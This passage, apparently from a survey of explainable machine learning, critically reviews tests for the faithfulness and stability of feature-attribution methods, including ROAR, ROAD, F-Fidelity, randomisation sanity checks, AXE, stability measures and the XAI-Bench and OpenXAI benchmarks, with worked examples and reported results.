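Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. Their network classified 76.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. A new network trained on photographs altered this way reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information, but the first network could not use it in this form. When random removal lowers accuracy this much, removing the pixels that an attribution ranks highest can lower it little further, so the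 test reveals little about whether those pixels were important.

Another experiment by Hooker and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell whether a model loses accuracy because the altered inputs are unfamiliar or because it depended on the removed features. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which carry information about the label, and tested the worst possible ranking, with those four last. As they removed the other features, a linear model lost accuracy quickly if it was not retrained, but a retrained model lost none until 75% of the features were gone. They conclude that the test without retraining wrongly rewards a bad ranking.

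In their formula, however, a single random disturbance affects all 16 features. A linear model can use the 12 uninformative features to cancel it, like the suppressors in the previous section. The original model's accuracy may therefore fall because it actually used those features. In that case, the result after retraining is correct about the data but wrong about the original model.

### Three repairs and their costs

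ROAR (Remove and Retrain), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in the same paper, trains a new model on the altered data. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) proposed ROAD (Remove and Debias), which keeps the original model but fills in missing pixels less noticeably. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) fine-tune a copy of the model, training it a little further so that it can handle missing features.

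| Test | What runs on the altered inputs | Main cost | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | the original model | a few model runs per input | the output depends on the top features, or the altered input confuses the model |
| ROAR | a new model trained on altered data | new training for every method and removal level | the top features held information about the label that the rest lack |
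| ROAD | the original model | about 1% of ROAR's running time | the output depends on detail that nearby pixels do not supply |
| F-Fidelity | a fine-tuned copy | one round of fine-tuning per model | the copy's accuracy depends on the top features |

### Retraining and what it misses

ROAR computes an attribution for every training and test image, replaces the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels with the average colour, and trains new networks from scratch on the altered images. If the attribution is good, the new networks should have low accuracy. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods and variants on three datasets, training five networks for each setting, or 1,350 in total. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation (a version of the gradient that discards negative signals inside the network) did no better than random scores. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad,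 which take the average square and the variance of many noisy attributions, clearly did better.

A method can do badly on ROAR even if its attributions are right about the original model. If that model relies on "excellent" and ignores "superb", a retrained model can use "superb" when "excellent" is removed, and accuracy stays the same. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and test several removal levels to catch the point where the last redundant feature is removed.

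*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues) points to negative scores as another cause. ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first, so it leaves those with strongly negative scores in place. These features often belong to the object. Stripes, for example, might be evidence for a tiger but stronger evidence for a zebra, and so receive a negative score when the network predicts "tiger". A retrained network can then recognise the tiger from its stripes. Ranking features by the absolute value of their scores removes this problem, but not the one with redundant features.

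Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the highest-ranked features and retrain on those, so that a good attribution leads to high accuracy. Their fastest version fine-tunes only the last layer, on a tenth of the data for a tenth of the usual training time, and is about 100 times faster. On three small image datasets, with 90% of the features removed, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients ranked below random scores under ROAR, whereas Integrated Gradients consistently ranked first under the new tests.

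Cai and colleagues count this as a success because they expected that order from theory. The check is weak, because they fill in missing pixels with the same baseline that Integrated Gradients uses. Still, the new tests do not automatically favour Integrated Gradients, which was almost indistinguishable from random scores on ImageNet photographs and a transformer network.

### Information in the shape of the removed region

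A retrained network can predict the label from the pattern of removed pixels. Rong and colleagues imagine a network that classifies whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution marks the object, so removal leaves a grey patch, and a retrained network can infer the answer from the patch's position. Accuracy stays high, so the good attribution gets a bad score. On CIFAR-10, a network given only the pattern of removed pixels, with no colours, reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full photographs.

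ROAD makes the pattern harder to detect by setting each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little noise. Each direct neighbour has weight 1/6 and each diagonal neighbour has weight 1/12. If some neighbours are missing as well, ROAD solves the equations for all the missing pixels together.

Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by removing the most important pixels first, then again by removing the least important first. With retraining and a fixed fill-in colour, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.01. With the new fill-in, it rose to 0.61. The new fill-in also raised the correlation between rankings with and without retraining, from 0.15 to 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first. Rong and colleagues therefore skip retraining, which cuts the time to test one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

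Agreement between two removal orders does not prove that either ranking is right. Rong and colleagues note that perfect agreement may not be desirable, since the two orders may measure different strengths. The fill-in also restores part of what the test is meant to remove. A missing pixel in a clear sky is filled with almost its original colour, so the output hardly changes even if the model used that pixel. The technique relies on neighbouring pixels being similar, so it has no direct equivalent for a table of ages, incomes and debts.

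ROAR and ROAD also seem to favour attributions that form large, smooth regions. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attribution maps without using the model or the image. Blurring cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the average result in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD. These results alone do not establish a bias, because blurring may make a noisy attribution more accurate, as averaging does for repeated measurements.

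A second experiment is more convincing. On photographs of birds, accuracy under ROAR was 71% when Song and colleagues removed random pixels covering half of each image, but only 28% when they removed one random rectangle of the same area. Neither removal depends on the model, so the difference is due to the shape of the removed region. Random rectangles would therefore be a fairer baseline than random pixels for a method with smooth maps, such as Grad-CAM.

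### Preparing the model for missing features

F-Fidelity starts by fine-tuning a copy of the model on inputs with random features missing, up to a share β of all d features. It then tests an attribution by removing a random selection from the s highest-ranked features. The number removed is

min(α·s, β·d)

where α is the share of the top features that the researcher would like to remove. For an image of 1,000 pixels with α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, testing the top 400 pixels would mean removing 200 of them, but the limit reduces this to 100. The score is the resulting fall in accuracy. A companion test removes features from outside the top s, where accuracy should barely change. The masks used for fine-tuning are random, so the copy cannot learn to read the label from their shape.

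Zheng and colleagues checked this test by mixing increasing amounts of random noise into an established method's attributions. More noise makes attributions worse, so they knew the correct order in advance. The table shows how well each test recovered that order when removing the highest-ranked features, with 1 for the correct order and −1 for the reverse. R-Fidelity is an earlier test that also removes a random selection of features, but without the fine-tuning or the limit.

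| Images and attribution | Ordinary removal | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, ordinary removal and ROAR gave better scores to noisier attributions, and F-Fidelity corrected most of this error. R-Fidelity did as well as F-Fidelity in the other three rows, so much of the improvement may come from removing fewer features. On sentences from film reviews, ordinary removal already recovered the correct order.

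Ranking damaged copies of one attribution is also easier than ranking different methods. Adding noise makes a good attribution worse by almost any standard, whereas a method that measures slopes and one that measures contributions can both be correct. Fine-tuning may also change the model, since a model that learns to cope with missing features may spread its reliance over more features.

Zheng and colleagues also use their test to estimate how many features matter. They prove that, under idealised assumptions, the score rises until s reaches the size of the most influential group of features, then eventually falls.

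### Randomising the model

An older check alters the model instead of the input. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, assumes that a useful attribution must depend on what the model has learned. Its parameter-randomisation test replaces trained weights with random ones and compares the attributions before and after. The researchers randomised all the weights at once, layer by layer until every layer was random, or in one layer while the others kept their trained weights. A second test compares the attributions for a model trained on the true labels with those for a model trained on shuffled labels. If an attribution hardly changes in these tests, it cannot help find faults in the model.

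The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM did not depend on the model's parameters, although both had done well on other measures.

However, passing the test is weak evidence of faithfulness. Random scores pass it, because a new draw bears no relation to the old one. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the result also depends on how the researcher randomises the weights. It suggests that random weights may make a network less smooth and its gradients noisier. An attribution could then change because of the noise alone.

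A correct method can also fail a randomisation test. For f = x₁ + x₂ at (10, 0.1), gradient × input gives (10, 0.1). If randomisation changes the weights from 1 and 1 to 0.5 and −0.8, gradient × input gives (5, −0.08). Both attributions are correct for their models, but they rank the features identically by absolute value, so comparing ranks would make the method look as if it ignores the model.

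*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the test's outcome also depends on the data, and uses a task designed to account for this. Each image contains several objects, such as a digit and a shape, but only one determines the label. A good attribution should highlight the digit for a model trained to recognise digits and the shape for a model trained to recognise shapes, and both maps should differ from those of a random network. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both passed, so the paper concludes that this kind of check gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

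### Testing with real data only

Rawal and colleagues avoid altered inputs because, they argue, tests that use them favour attribution methods that use the same alterations. Yeh and colleagues had already shown this for infidelity. For example, if a test measures the squared error of an attribution's predictions for noisy copies of the input, LIME with the same noise scores best by definition.

The argument does not quite apply to PGI, which depends only on which features rank highest and never uses the scores to predict an output. PGI can still have the preference that Rawal and colleagues describe. In the linear example, it favours the feature with the largest slope, which LIME with noise also ranks first.

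PGI also depends on the amount of noise. In one example, a model predicts yes whenever x₁ is above zero and ignores x₂, and the input is (2, 2). Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 almost never pushes x₁ below zero, so PGI is practically zero for both features. With a standard deviation of 2, the prediction changes 16% of the time, but many of the altered inputs are unlike the real data.

Their alternative, AXE (ground-truth Agnostic eXplanation Evaluation), measures how well the top features predict the model's output. For each input, AXE keeps the n features with the largest absolute scores, finds the k cases in the dataset that are most similar on those features, and uses the model's predictions for these neighbours to guess its prediction for the input. The score is the share of correct guesses. An implementation must exclude the input from its own neighbours, which the published algorithm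 does not mention. Otherwise, almost any attribution would get a perfect score with k = 1.

For the diabetes patient in the first section, AXE with four features and five neighbours gives SHAP a score of 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the gradient 0.4. Each neighbour counts for 0.2, so SHAP's lead over Integrated Gradients is a difference of one neighbouring patient.

Rawal and colleagues then made ten comparisons on lending and criminal-justice data, using models that other researchers had built to mislead LIME and SHAP. They knew which feature determined each model's predictions, so they could check whether each test gave a higher score to attributions that ranked this feature first than to attributions that ranked a misleading feature first.

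| Test | Failures in ten comparisons |
|---|---|
| PGI | 3 |
| PGU | 7, of which two were partial |
| AXE | 0 |

In the two partial failures, PGU ranked the correct attribution above only one of the two misleading ones. AXE scored the correct attributions at 0.955 or higher and the misleading ones below 0.77.

AXE's results on models of this kind are strong, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary models, because PGI and PGU also rely on altered inputs and these models are especially hard for such tests. The comparisons also suit AXE because a single feature determines each prediction.

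Suppose instead that a model answers yes when x₁ and x₂ have the same sign, and that the data are spread evenly around zero. Neighbours chosen on x₁ alone match the model's answer only half the time, which is no better than neighbours chosen on an unused feature. AXE detects the importance of x₁ only if x₁ and x₂ are both among the top n features. Rawal and colleagues suggest combining the scores for all values of n, which reduces this problem.

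### Features that predict the output without affecting it

AXE can also give a high score to a feature that the model ignores. Suppose a model answers yes when x₁ + ½x₃ is above zero, where x₁ and x₃ are independent standard normal variables. A third feature, x₂, is also standard normal and has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁, but the model does not use it. The table shows roughly what score AXE would give each feature on its own, with a large dataset and enough neighbours.

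| Top feature | Used by the model | AXE score, n = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | yes | 85% |
| x₂ | no | 80% |
| x₃ | yes | 65% |

An attribution that puts x₂ first therefore scores higher than one that puts x₃ first, although changing x₂ never changes the answer. AXE can also underrate a feature the model uses, if that feature is a suppressor. In the earlier disease example, the patient's sex is independent of the model's output, so by itself it would score no better than chance even though the model uses it.

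Rawal and colleagues accept only real data because they hold that the explanation of a real case should not depend on how the model treats inputs that never occur, and that a test should not share the assumptions of the methods it evaluates. They also cite user studies in which explanations were useful when they helped people predict what a model would do. By that standard x₂ deserves credit, because someone who knows its value can usually guess the model's output.

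This is a reasonable standard for a user who wants to predict the model's answers to similar cases, but it is not enough for an auditor who needs to know whether a lender's model uses race or a closely correlated postcode. An attribution to race could score well on AXE whichever of the two the model uses.

A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions, possibly for different reasons. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) argue that a good test should favour different attributions when the models work differently, and they present AXE as a way to reveal such differences.

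But AXE uses only the dataset, the model's predictions and the attributions. It must therefore score any given attribution identically for two models that make the same predictions throughout the dataset, even if one uses x₁ and the other uses an exact copy of it. The paper's experiment cannot show whether AXE detects which feature a model uses, because it consists of the same ten comparisons, in which the related models rely on the same feature for real cases. To find out which of two interchangeable features a model uses, an auditor needs inputs in which those features differ. If the real data contain none, the auditor has to create them, and the model may then respond to how unusual they are.

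## Does an attribution stay the same when the input, the settings or the trained model change?

A loan applicant may see a different attribution if she corrects a small error in her application, if the bank reruns its explanation software, or if the bank retrains its model. If two runs use the same model, input and baseline, any difference between them must be an error, because the correct attribution has not changed. But if the input or the model changes, the correct attribution may change too.

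### Small changes to the input

In 2018, David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola argued that similar inputs should have similar explanations. They proposed measuring the largest change in the attribution per unit of change in the input:

max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

The maximum runs over inputs x′ close to x with the same predicted class, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. In 2019, Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues found that changes to an image too small to see can drastically alter its attribution without changing the prediction (recounted in Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026, *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*).

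Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, object that the 2018 measure assumes a model behaves alike on similar inputs. In a small neural network, they found neighbouring points with the same predicted class whose internal activations were far apart. They argue that an explanation should vary where the model's behaviour does, and propose relative measures of stability. Two of them are relative input stability (RIS) and relative output stability (ROS):

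RIS = max ‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖ / max(‖(x − x′) / x‖, ε)

ROS = max ‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖ / max(‖h(x) − h(x′)‖, ε)

Dividing by φ(x) and x separately for each feature turns the changes into proportions. The function h gives the model's raw outputs before it picks a class, and the small constant ε prevents division by zero. A third measure uses the network's internal activations in place of the input. Despite the measures' names, a higher value means a less stable attribution.

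If f = x² and the attribution is the gradient, 2x, moving x from 1 to 1.1 raises the attribution from 2 to 2.2. The attribution and the input both change by 10%, so the ratio in RIS is 1. The output rises by 0.21, so the ratio in ROS is 0.1 / 0.21, or about 0.48.

Both measures give a lot of weight to features that hardly matter. Changing an attribution from (5, 0.001) to (5, 0.002) counts as much as changing it from (5, 0.001) to (10, 0.001), because one score doubles in each case. ROS also depends on the scale of the raw outputs. Multiplying them all by 10 leaves the predicted classes and the proportional changes in the gradient the same, but divides ROS by 10. ROS can therefore be used to compare attribution methods on the same model, but not to compare different models.

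Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues tested methods on three tabular datasets and found that SmoothGrad was the most stable on average by the measures based on activations and outputs. This is unsurprising because SmoothGrad averages the gradient over nearby inputs.

### Rotated and noisy photographs

If rotating a photograph changes the prediction from "cat" to "dog", the attribution should change as well. This change doesn't show that the attribution method is unstable, so Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar compared attributions only for pairs of images with the same predicted class. They altered photographs in five ways: a rotation of 15 degrees, a shift of 20 pixels, a 50% increase in brightness, random noise and strong JPEG compression. They explained the predictions of four networks with Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, LIME and GradientSHAP, a gradient-based approximation of SHAP.

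Their benchmark has three measures and averages them into a combined score. Structural similarity compares two attribution maps window by window, and is high if the scores rise and fall in the same places. Rank correlation compares the order of all 150,528 scores, one for each colour channel of each pixel, and the researchers rescale it to run from 0 to 1. Top-100 overlap is the number of scores in the top 100 of both maps, divided by the number in the top 100 of at least one.

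The table shows the results for ImageNet photographs. The three separate measures are averages over all five alterations. The last two columns average the scores for the four networks in the supplement to the *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*.

| Method | Structural similarity | Rank correlation (rescaled) | Top-100 overlap | Combined, rotation | Combined, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
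| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

The rescaling makes weak agreement look stronger than it is. Two unrelated maps would score about 0.5 on the rescaled rank correlation, so the 0.60 for Integrated Gradients corresponds to an ordinary correlation of only 0.21. For Grad-CAM the ordinary correlation is 0.93.

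Only rotation and noise left enough pairs to rely on. On ImageNet, rotation preserved the prediction for 36% to 68% of images, depending on the network, and noise for 70% to 73%. Each of the other three alterations preserved it for less than 0.1%, or fewer than 40 of the 40,000 images. That is surprisingly low, since networks trained on ImageNet usually recognise a slightly shifted or compressed photograph, and it conflicts with the main paper's statement that every condition kept at least 553 pairs. This part of the experiment may be faulty. Under rotation and noise, Grad-CAM ranked first and LIME last for every network on ImageNet and the two other datasets.

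Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar conclude that geometric changes disturb attributions more than noise does. But they compare the maps pixel by pixel without first undoing any rotation. If a map highlights a dog's ear before and after a rotation, the highlighted pixels have moved with the ear, and the benchmark counts this as instability. The comparison also favours coarse maps. A 15-degree rotation moves a point that is 100 pixels from the centre by about 26 pixels, less than the 32-pixel width of one cell in a typical Grad-CAM map. The results for noise do not have this problem, because noise does not move the object.

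The check on predictions is also incomplete, because a network's confidence in "cat" could fall from 0.99 to 0.40 while "cat" remained the top class. A faithful attribution might well change in that case. The researchers suggest excluding such pairs in future.

### Random samples and the choice of baseline

LIME fits its linear function to random samples, so two runs on the same prediction can give different coefficients. *S-LIME* (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one case from a breast-cancer dataset, and the top five features varied from run to run. *Green LIME* (2025) reports that this instability is the most frequent criticism of LIME.

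More samples reduce the noise, but it is hard to know in advance how many a given case needs. On IMDB film reviews, *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) found that below about 4,000 samples, a slight change in the number of samples produced a very different explanation. Some earlier analyses had used 500. For images, *GLIME* (2023) traces the problem to LIME's default weighting, which gives many samples so little weight that the coefficients converge slowly.

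KernelSHAP also has random error from the sets of features it samples. The background data can add more, because software often fills in missing features from a random sample of about 100 cases instead of the whole dataset. Suppose f = x₁ + x₂, the features are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an applicant has the values (0.50, 0.45). SHAP gives (0.50, 0.45) relative to the whole dataset. With a background of 100 random cases, each score is typically off by 0.1, and x₂ scores higher than x₁ in about 36% of runs. With 1,000 cases, this falls to 13%.

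*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two runs of SHAP on the same model and applicant shared none of their top three features. The model, a network trained on the German Credit data, refused the applicant with high confidence. In one run, the top features were the credit amount, existing credit lines and the loan's duration. In the other, they were savings, the state of the checking account and credit history.

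The researchers found such changes across four tabular datasets and several kinds of model. They also found that the usual measure of instability, the Euclidean distance between two attributions, can miss it, because two attributions can be close together and still have different top features.

One remedy is to replace the random background with a fixed summary of the data, made by grouping similar cases and using the centre of each group. Hwang and colleagues found that this made repeated runs agree more closely, but sometimes moved the scores far from those for the full training data. The summary is a different baseline, so the correct scores are different too. Fixing the random seed also makes the output repeatable, but it doesn't make it more accurate.

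A lender that deliberately changes the baseline is asking a different question, so the attribution should change. Once the lender has chosen a baseline, it should use enough samples that a rerun gives the same attribution.

### Retrained models and collinear features

Retraining can change an attribution even if the new model is just as accurate as the old one. Caraker and colleagues study its effect on global rankings, which order features by their average absolute score over many cases. They want a ranking to have three properties:

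- It is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's scores do.
- It is stable if it is the same for every retrained model.
- It is complete if it ranks every pair of features. This has nothing to do with scores adding up to the output.

By their theorem, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if equally good models rank two features in opposite orders. Suppose model A gives income a higher score than debt, and model B does the reverse. A complete ranking must put one of them first. If it puts income first, stability requires the same order for model B, which is unfaithful to model B. Putting debt first is unfaithful to model A for the same reason. The researchers checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step.

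Collinear features make such disagreements likely, but only if the features are similarly important. If x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ in the data, the models f = x₁ and f = x₂ make identical predictions but rank the two features in opposite order. In a breast-cancer dataset, two measures of the size of cell nuclei, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98 and switched ranks in 48% of comparisons between retrained models. In data from Lending Club, a loan company, a borrower's age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86 but never switched ranks, because age was about three times as important to the models.

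To see how common the problem is, the researchers trained 20 gradient-boosted tree models on each of 77 public datasets. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, the less common order of importance appeared in more than 10% of the models. Fifty-two datasets (68%) were unstable, including 40 of the 43 with at least 20 features.

The 68% includes every dataset with at least one unstable pair, even if the two features barely affect the model. The paper's introduction wrongly describes it as the share of datasets in which the most important feature changes. A dataset with 100 features has 4,950 pairs, so finding at least one unstable pair is easy. However, 20 models are too few to detect every borderline case, so the true share may be higher.

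Retraining a model can change its attributions much more than sampling noise does. Caraker and colleagues recomputed KernelSHAP 20 times for one neural network on the breast-cancer data and found that 11% of feature pairs were unstable, or 4% with a larger background sample. When they instead retrained the network 20 times, 87% were unstable. Hwang and colleagues found that retraining generally mattered more than sampling noise on small datasets, but sampling noise mattered more on large ones. They examined single predictions, where the noise cannot average out over many cases as it does in a global ranking.

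### What averaging over models can repair

Caraker and colleagues propose to average the SHAP scores over at least 25 retrained models and to report a tie between features that the average cannot separate. This gives up completeness to gain stability. Let Δ be the expected gap between two features' scores and σ the standard deviation of that gap from one model to the next. If the gaps are normally distributed, an average over M models puts the features in the wrong order with probability

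Φ(−√M · Δ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For perimeter and area in the breast-cancer data, Δ/σ is about 0.15. A single model is then wrong 44% of the time and an average over 25 models 23% of the time, although the researchers measured 30%. Getting the error down to 5% would take about 120 models.

The reported absence of reversals with 50 models does not show that 50 are enough, because only 50 were trained and an average over all of them can produce only one ranking. Averaging over 25 models does achieve an error below 5% for pairs with a Δ/σ of at least 0.33.

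Even after averaging, two interchangeable features will almost never have exactly equal scores, so chance still decides which ranks higher. The researchers therefore divide the average gap between the two features by its standard error, σ/√M, and treat them as tied if the result is below 1.96.

The averaged ranking describes a typical retrained model, which may differ from the one in use. In a simulation with 25 credit models, 43% of refused applicants would have received a different main reason depending on which model the lender used. Each reason could be correct for its own model. If the lender's model relies on salary and ignores bonuses, a notice that names both includes a factor that only other models used. Such a notice is hard to reconcile with the US requirement that the reasons describe the factors actually considered. The average suits a scientist better who wants to know which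 measurements help predict a disease, because that question is not about one trained model.

The theorem requires only two models with opposite rankings, but the paper's numerical predictions rest on stronger assumptions. The prediction that collinear features switch places half the time assumes they are exactly interchangeable. For gradient-boosted trees, the paper also derives a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the score of the dominant feature and that of another feature whose correlation with it is ρ. This assumes that scores are proportional to how often the trees use a feature, and that the first feature chosen captures all the information it shares with the others. The formula is a rough guide at best. At a correlation of 0.9 it predicts a ratio of 5.3, but the paper reports measured ratios of 2.0 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees of depth three.

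Attributions for single predictions can be more stable than global rankings, although Caraker and colleagues also argue that they are at least as unstable under certain conditions. Suppose that for half of all applicants, every model gives income a score of about 3 and debt a score of about 1, and that the scores are reversed for the other half. Both features then have a global average of about 2, so tiny differences between models can switch their global order. But for any given applicant, every model ranks the two features in the same order.

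### When an honest attribution should change

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose four axioms for a reliable explanation. It should change little when someone adds slight noise to the input, when the model changes slightly, or when the data shift slightly, for instance from one moment to the next. It should also stay consistent when someone merges two features that carry the same information. For each kind of change, they calculate the average distance Δ between the attributions before and after, called the drift, and convert it into an index:

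reliability = 1 / (1 + Δ)

A perfectly stable attribution has an index of 1. The table shows the drift for a network trained on recordings of brain activity, where lower values are more stable.

| Method | Input noise | Merged features | Next moment | Model update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.997 | 0.971 | 0.024 | 0.682 |
| SHAP | 0.949 | 0.914 | 0.012 | 0.841 |
| Random scores | 7.066 | 7.091 | 0.004 | 0.602 |

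Random scores did worst under input noise and merged features but best in the other two columns, so low drift alone cannot identify a good method. Other results also need caution. On a dataset of human movement, the paper reports a drift of −0.29 for SHAP after model updates, but a distance cannot be negative. The researchers' own method, MCIR, has zero drift everywhere by construction. The index can also depend on units. With Euclidean distance, a drift of 0.1 gives an index of 0.91, but if the same scores are expressed as percentages, the drift becomes 10 and the index 0.09.

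The axiom about merged features can conflict with faithfulness. When the researchers duplicated a sensor reading, Integrated Gradients split the credit between the two copies, giving them 0.42 and 0.40. This split correctly describes a network that uses both copies, but the researchers count it as a failure.

Sengupta and colleagues tested a constant attribution and found that its reliability index over time was a perfect 1.0, compared with 0.21 for gradient × input. When they trained linear models on the features that each attribution ranked highest, the features from gradient × input explained 87% of the variation in the target, and those from the constant attribution explained none. They conclude that reliability in their sense is necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

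A faithful attribution does not have to stay the same after a small change in the input if the model itself changes its behaviour abruptly. Suppose a lender's model scores applicants with incomes below $30,000 on their savings and everyone else on their debts. Two applicants who are identical except that one earns $29,900 and the other $30,100 are both refused. A faithful attribution gives most of the credit for the refusal to savings for the first applicant and to debts for the second, so an attribution that stayed the same would mislead at least one of them. Fokkema and colleagues' result on recourse is another case where requiring continuity can make the advice worse.

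Some definitions of stability are meant to allow for this. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) cites one that requires attributions to stay similar only when the features that vary are unimportant. That would permit the jump at $30,000, since income matters there. But to apply this definition, a tester must already know which features are unimportant, which is what the attribution was supposed to show.

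A model with a known formula avoids this difficulty because a tester can calculate how much the correct attribution changes and compare that with the method's change. For example, if the attribution is meant to be the slope of f = x², it should rise from 2 to 2.2 as x goes from 1 to 1.1. A method that returned 2 at both points would be stable but wrong at x = 1.1.

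## Which methods do well on tabular data?

Two benchmarks for tabular data, XAI-Bench and OpenXAI, rank attribution methods very differently. SHAP is among the better methods in XAI-Bench but does little better than random scores in OpenXAI. Both results can be right, because the benchmarks use different definitions of a correct attribution.

### XAI-Bench

Many tests depend on which values a missing feature would typically take, given the values of the other features. Nobody knows this distribution for real data, so *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) introduces XAI-Bench, which uses artificial data. The features usually come from a normal distribution in which every pair has the same correlation ρ, so the distribution of the missing feature can be calculated exactly. The label is computed from the features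 with a formula, such as a weighted sum or a sum of curves, and a model is then trained on this data.

The benchmark has five tests:

- Faithfulness is the correlation between a method's scores and the change in output when each feature in turn takes its expected value given the others.
- Monotonicity adds the features in order of their scores and compares the effects of successive features.
- ROAR retrains the model without the top features.
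- GT-Shapley is the correlation with exact conditional SHAP scores.
- Infidelity compares predicted with actual changes in output.

The table shows results for a neural network, averaged over ten runs, with labels generated from a sum of curves and ρ = 0.5. SHAPR estimates conditional SHAP scores. MAPLE fits a linear model to cases it selects as similar to the input, and breakDown adds the feature with the largest effect at each step.

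| Test | Random scores | SHAP | SHAPR | LIME | MAPLE | breakDown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.002 | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.524 | 0.478 | 0.110 |
| Monotonicity | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.550 | 0.517 | 0.543 | 0.562 |
| ROAR | 0.380 | 0.455 | 0.465 | 0.432 | 0.432 | 0.329 |
| GT-Shapley | 0.004 | 0.810 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.530 | −0.127 |
| Infidelity (lower is better) | 0.114 | 0.050 | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.019 | 0.126 |

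SHAPR leads on three tests, but its lead on GT-Shapley is almost guaranteed, because that test measures agreement with conditional SHAP values, which SHAPR is designed to estimate. Ordinary SHAP scores 0.810 on that test partly because it computes a different quantity. Liu and colleagues advise against using conditional SHAP to explain a refused loan, because it can credit features that the model does not use. Their library can also run the tests with missing features drawn independently of the others.

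The monotonicity test hardly distinguishes any method from random scores. The paper's text also defines monotonicity in the opposite direction from its formula, so breakDown's first place on this test means little.

Liu and colleagues also made synthetic versions of real datasets, including one on wine quality. They generated features with the same correlations as the eleven chemical measurements in the real data and took the labels from the most similar real wines. With a decision tree as the model, SHAPR again came first on GT-Shapley, at 0.945, but its ROAR score of 0.549 was below the 0.698 for random attributions. MAPLE did best on ROAR, at 0.818, but scored only 0.034 on faithfulness.

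Agarwal and colleagues call XAI-Bench unreliable because a model trained on artificial data may not use the features that determined the labels. But XAI-Bench's tests all run the trained model, or retrained versions of it for ROAR, rather than taking the correct attribution from the labels. The exact SHAP scores would therefore reflect any substitute feature the model relied on. Agarwal and colleagues also object that artificial data may not resemble real data, a limit that Liu and colleagues accept.

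### OpenXAI's data and tests

Agarwal and colleagues designed a data generator to make accurate models follow the ground truth. It produces cases with 20 features each, grouped in ten well-separated clusters. In each cluster, every feature has a 25% chance of mattering, and the label depends on a sum of the features that matter, with random weights between −1 and 1. The features are independent within a cluster, so a model can't substitute one for another there.

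They offer a proof that the most accurate model on such data must rely on the same features that the labels depend on, in the same order of importance, in every cluster. They argue that if a model did not, someone could build a more accurate one.

This step does not always hold in practice. Suppose the labels in one cluster are positive whenever 0.9x₁ + 0.5x₂ is above zero, and the cluster is centred on x₁ = 6 and x₂ = 0. The sum is almost always positive there, so a model that predicts positive for the whole cluster is wrong in fewer than one case in ten million. Learning the two weights would barely reduce its training error.

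A model also has to identify which cluster a case belongs to, and it may use features to do this that have no weight in that cluster's labels. SHAP with a baseline drawn from all the clusters could correctly credit those features, but the benchmark would count this as an error.

However, the published scores do not depend on the guarantee. A logistic regression has one coefficient per feature, so it cannot follow ten different rules. Agarwal and colleagues instead compare the attributions for the logistic regression with its coefficients, and they report no comparison with a ground truth for neural networks.

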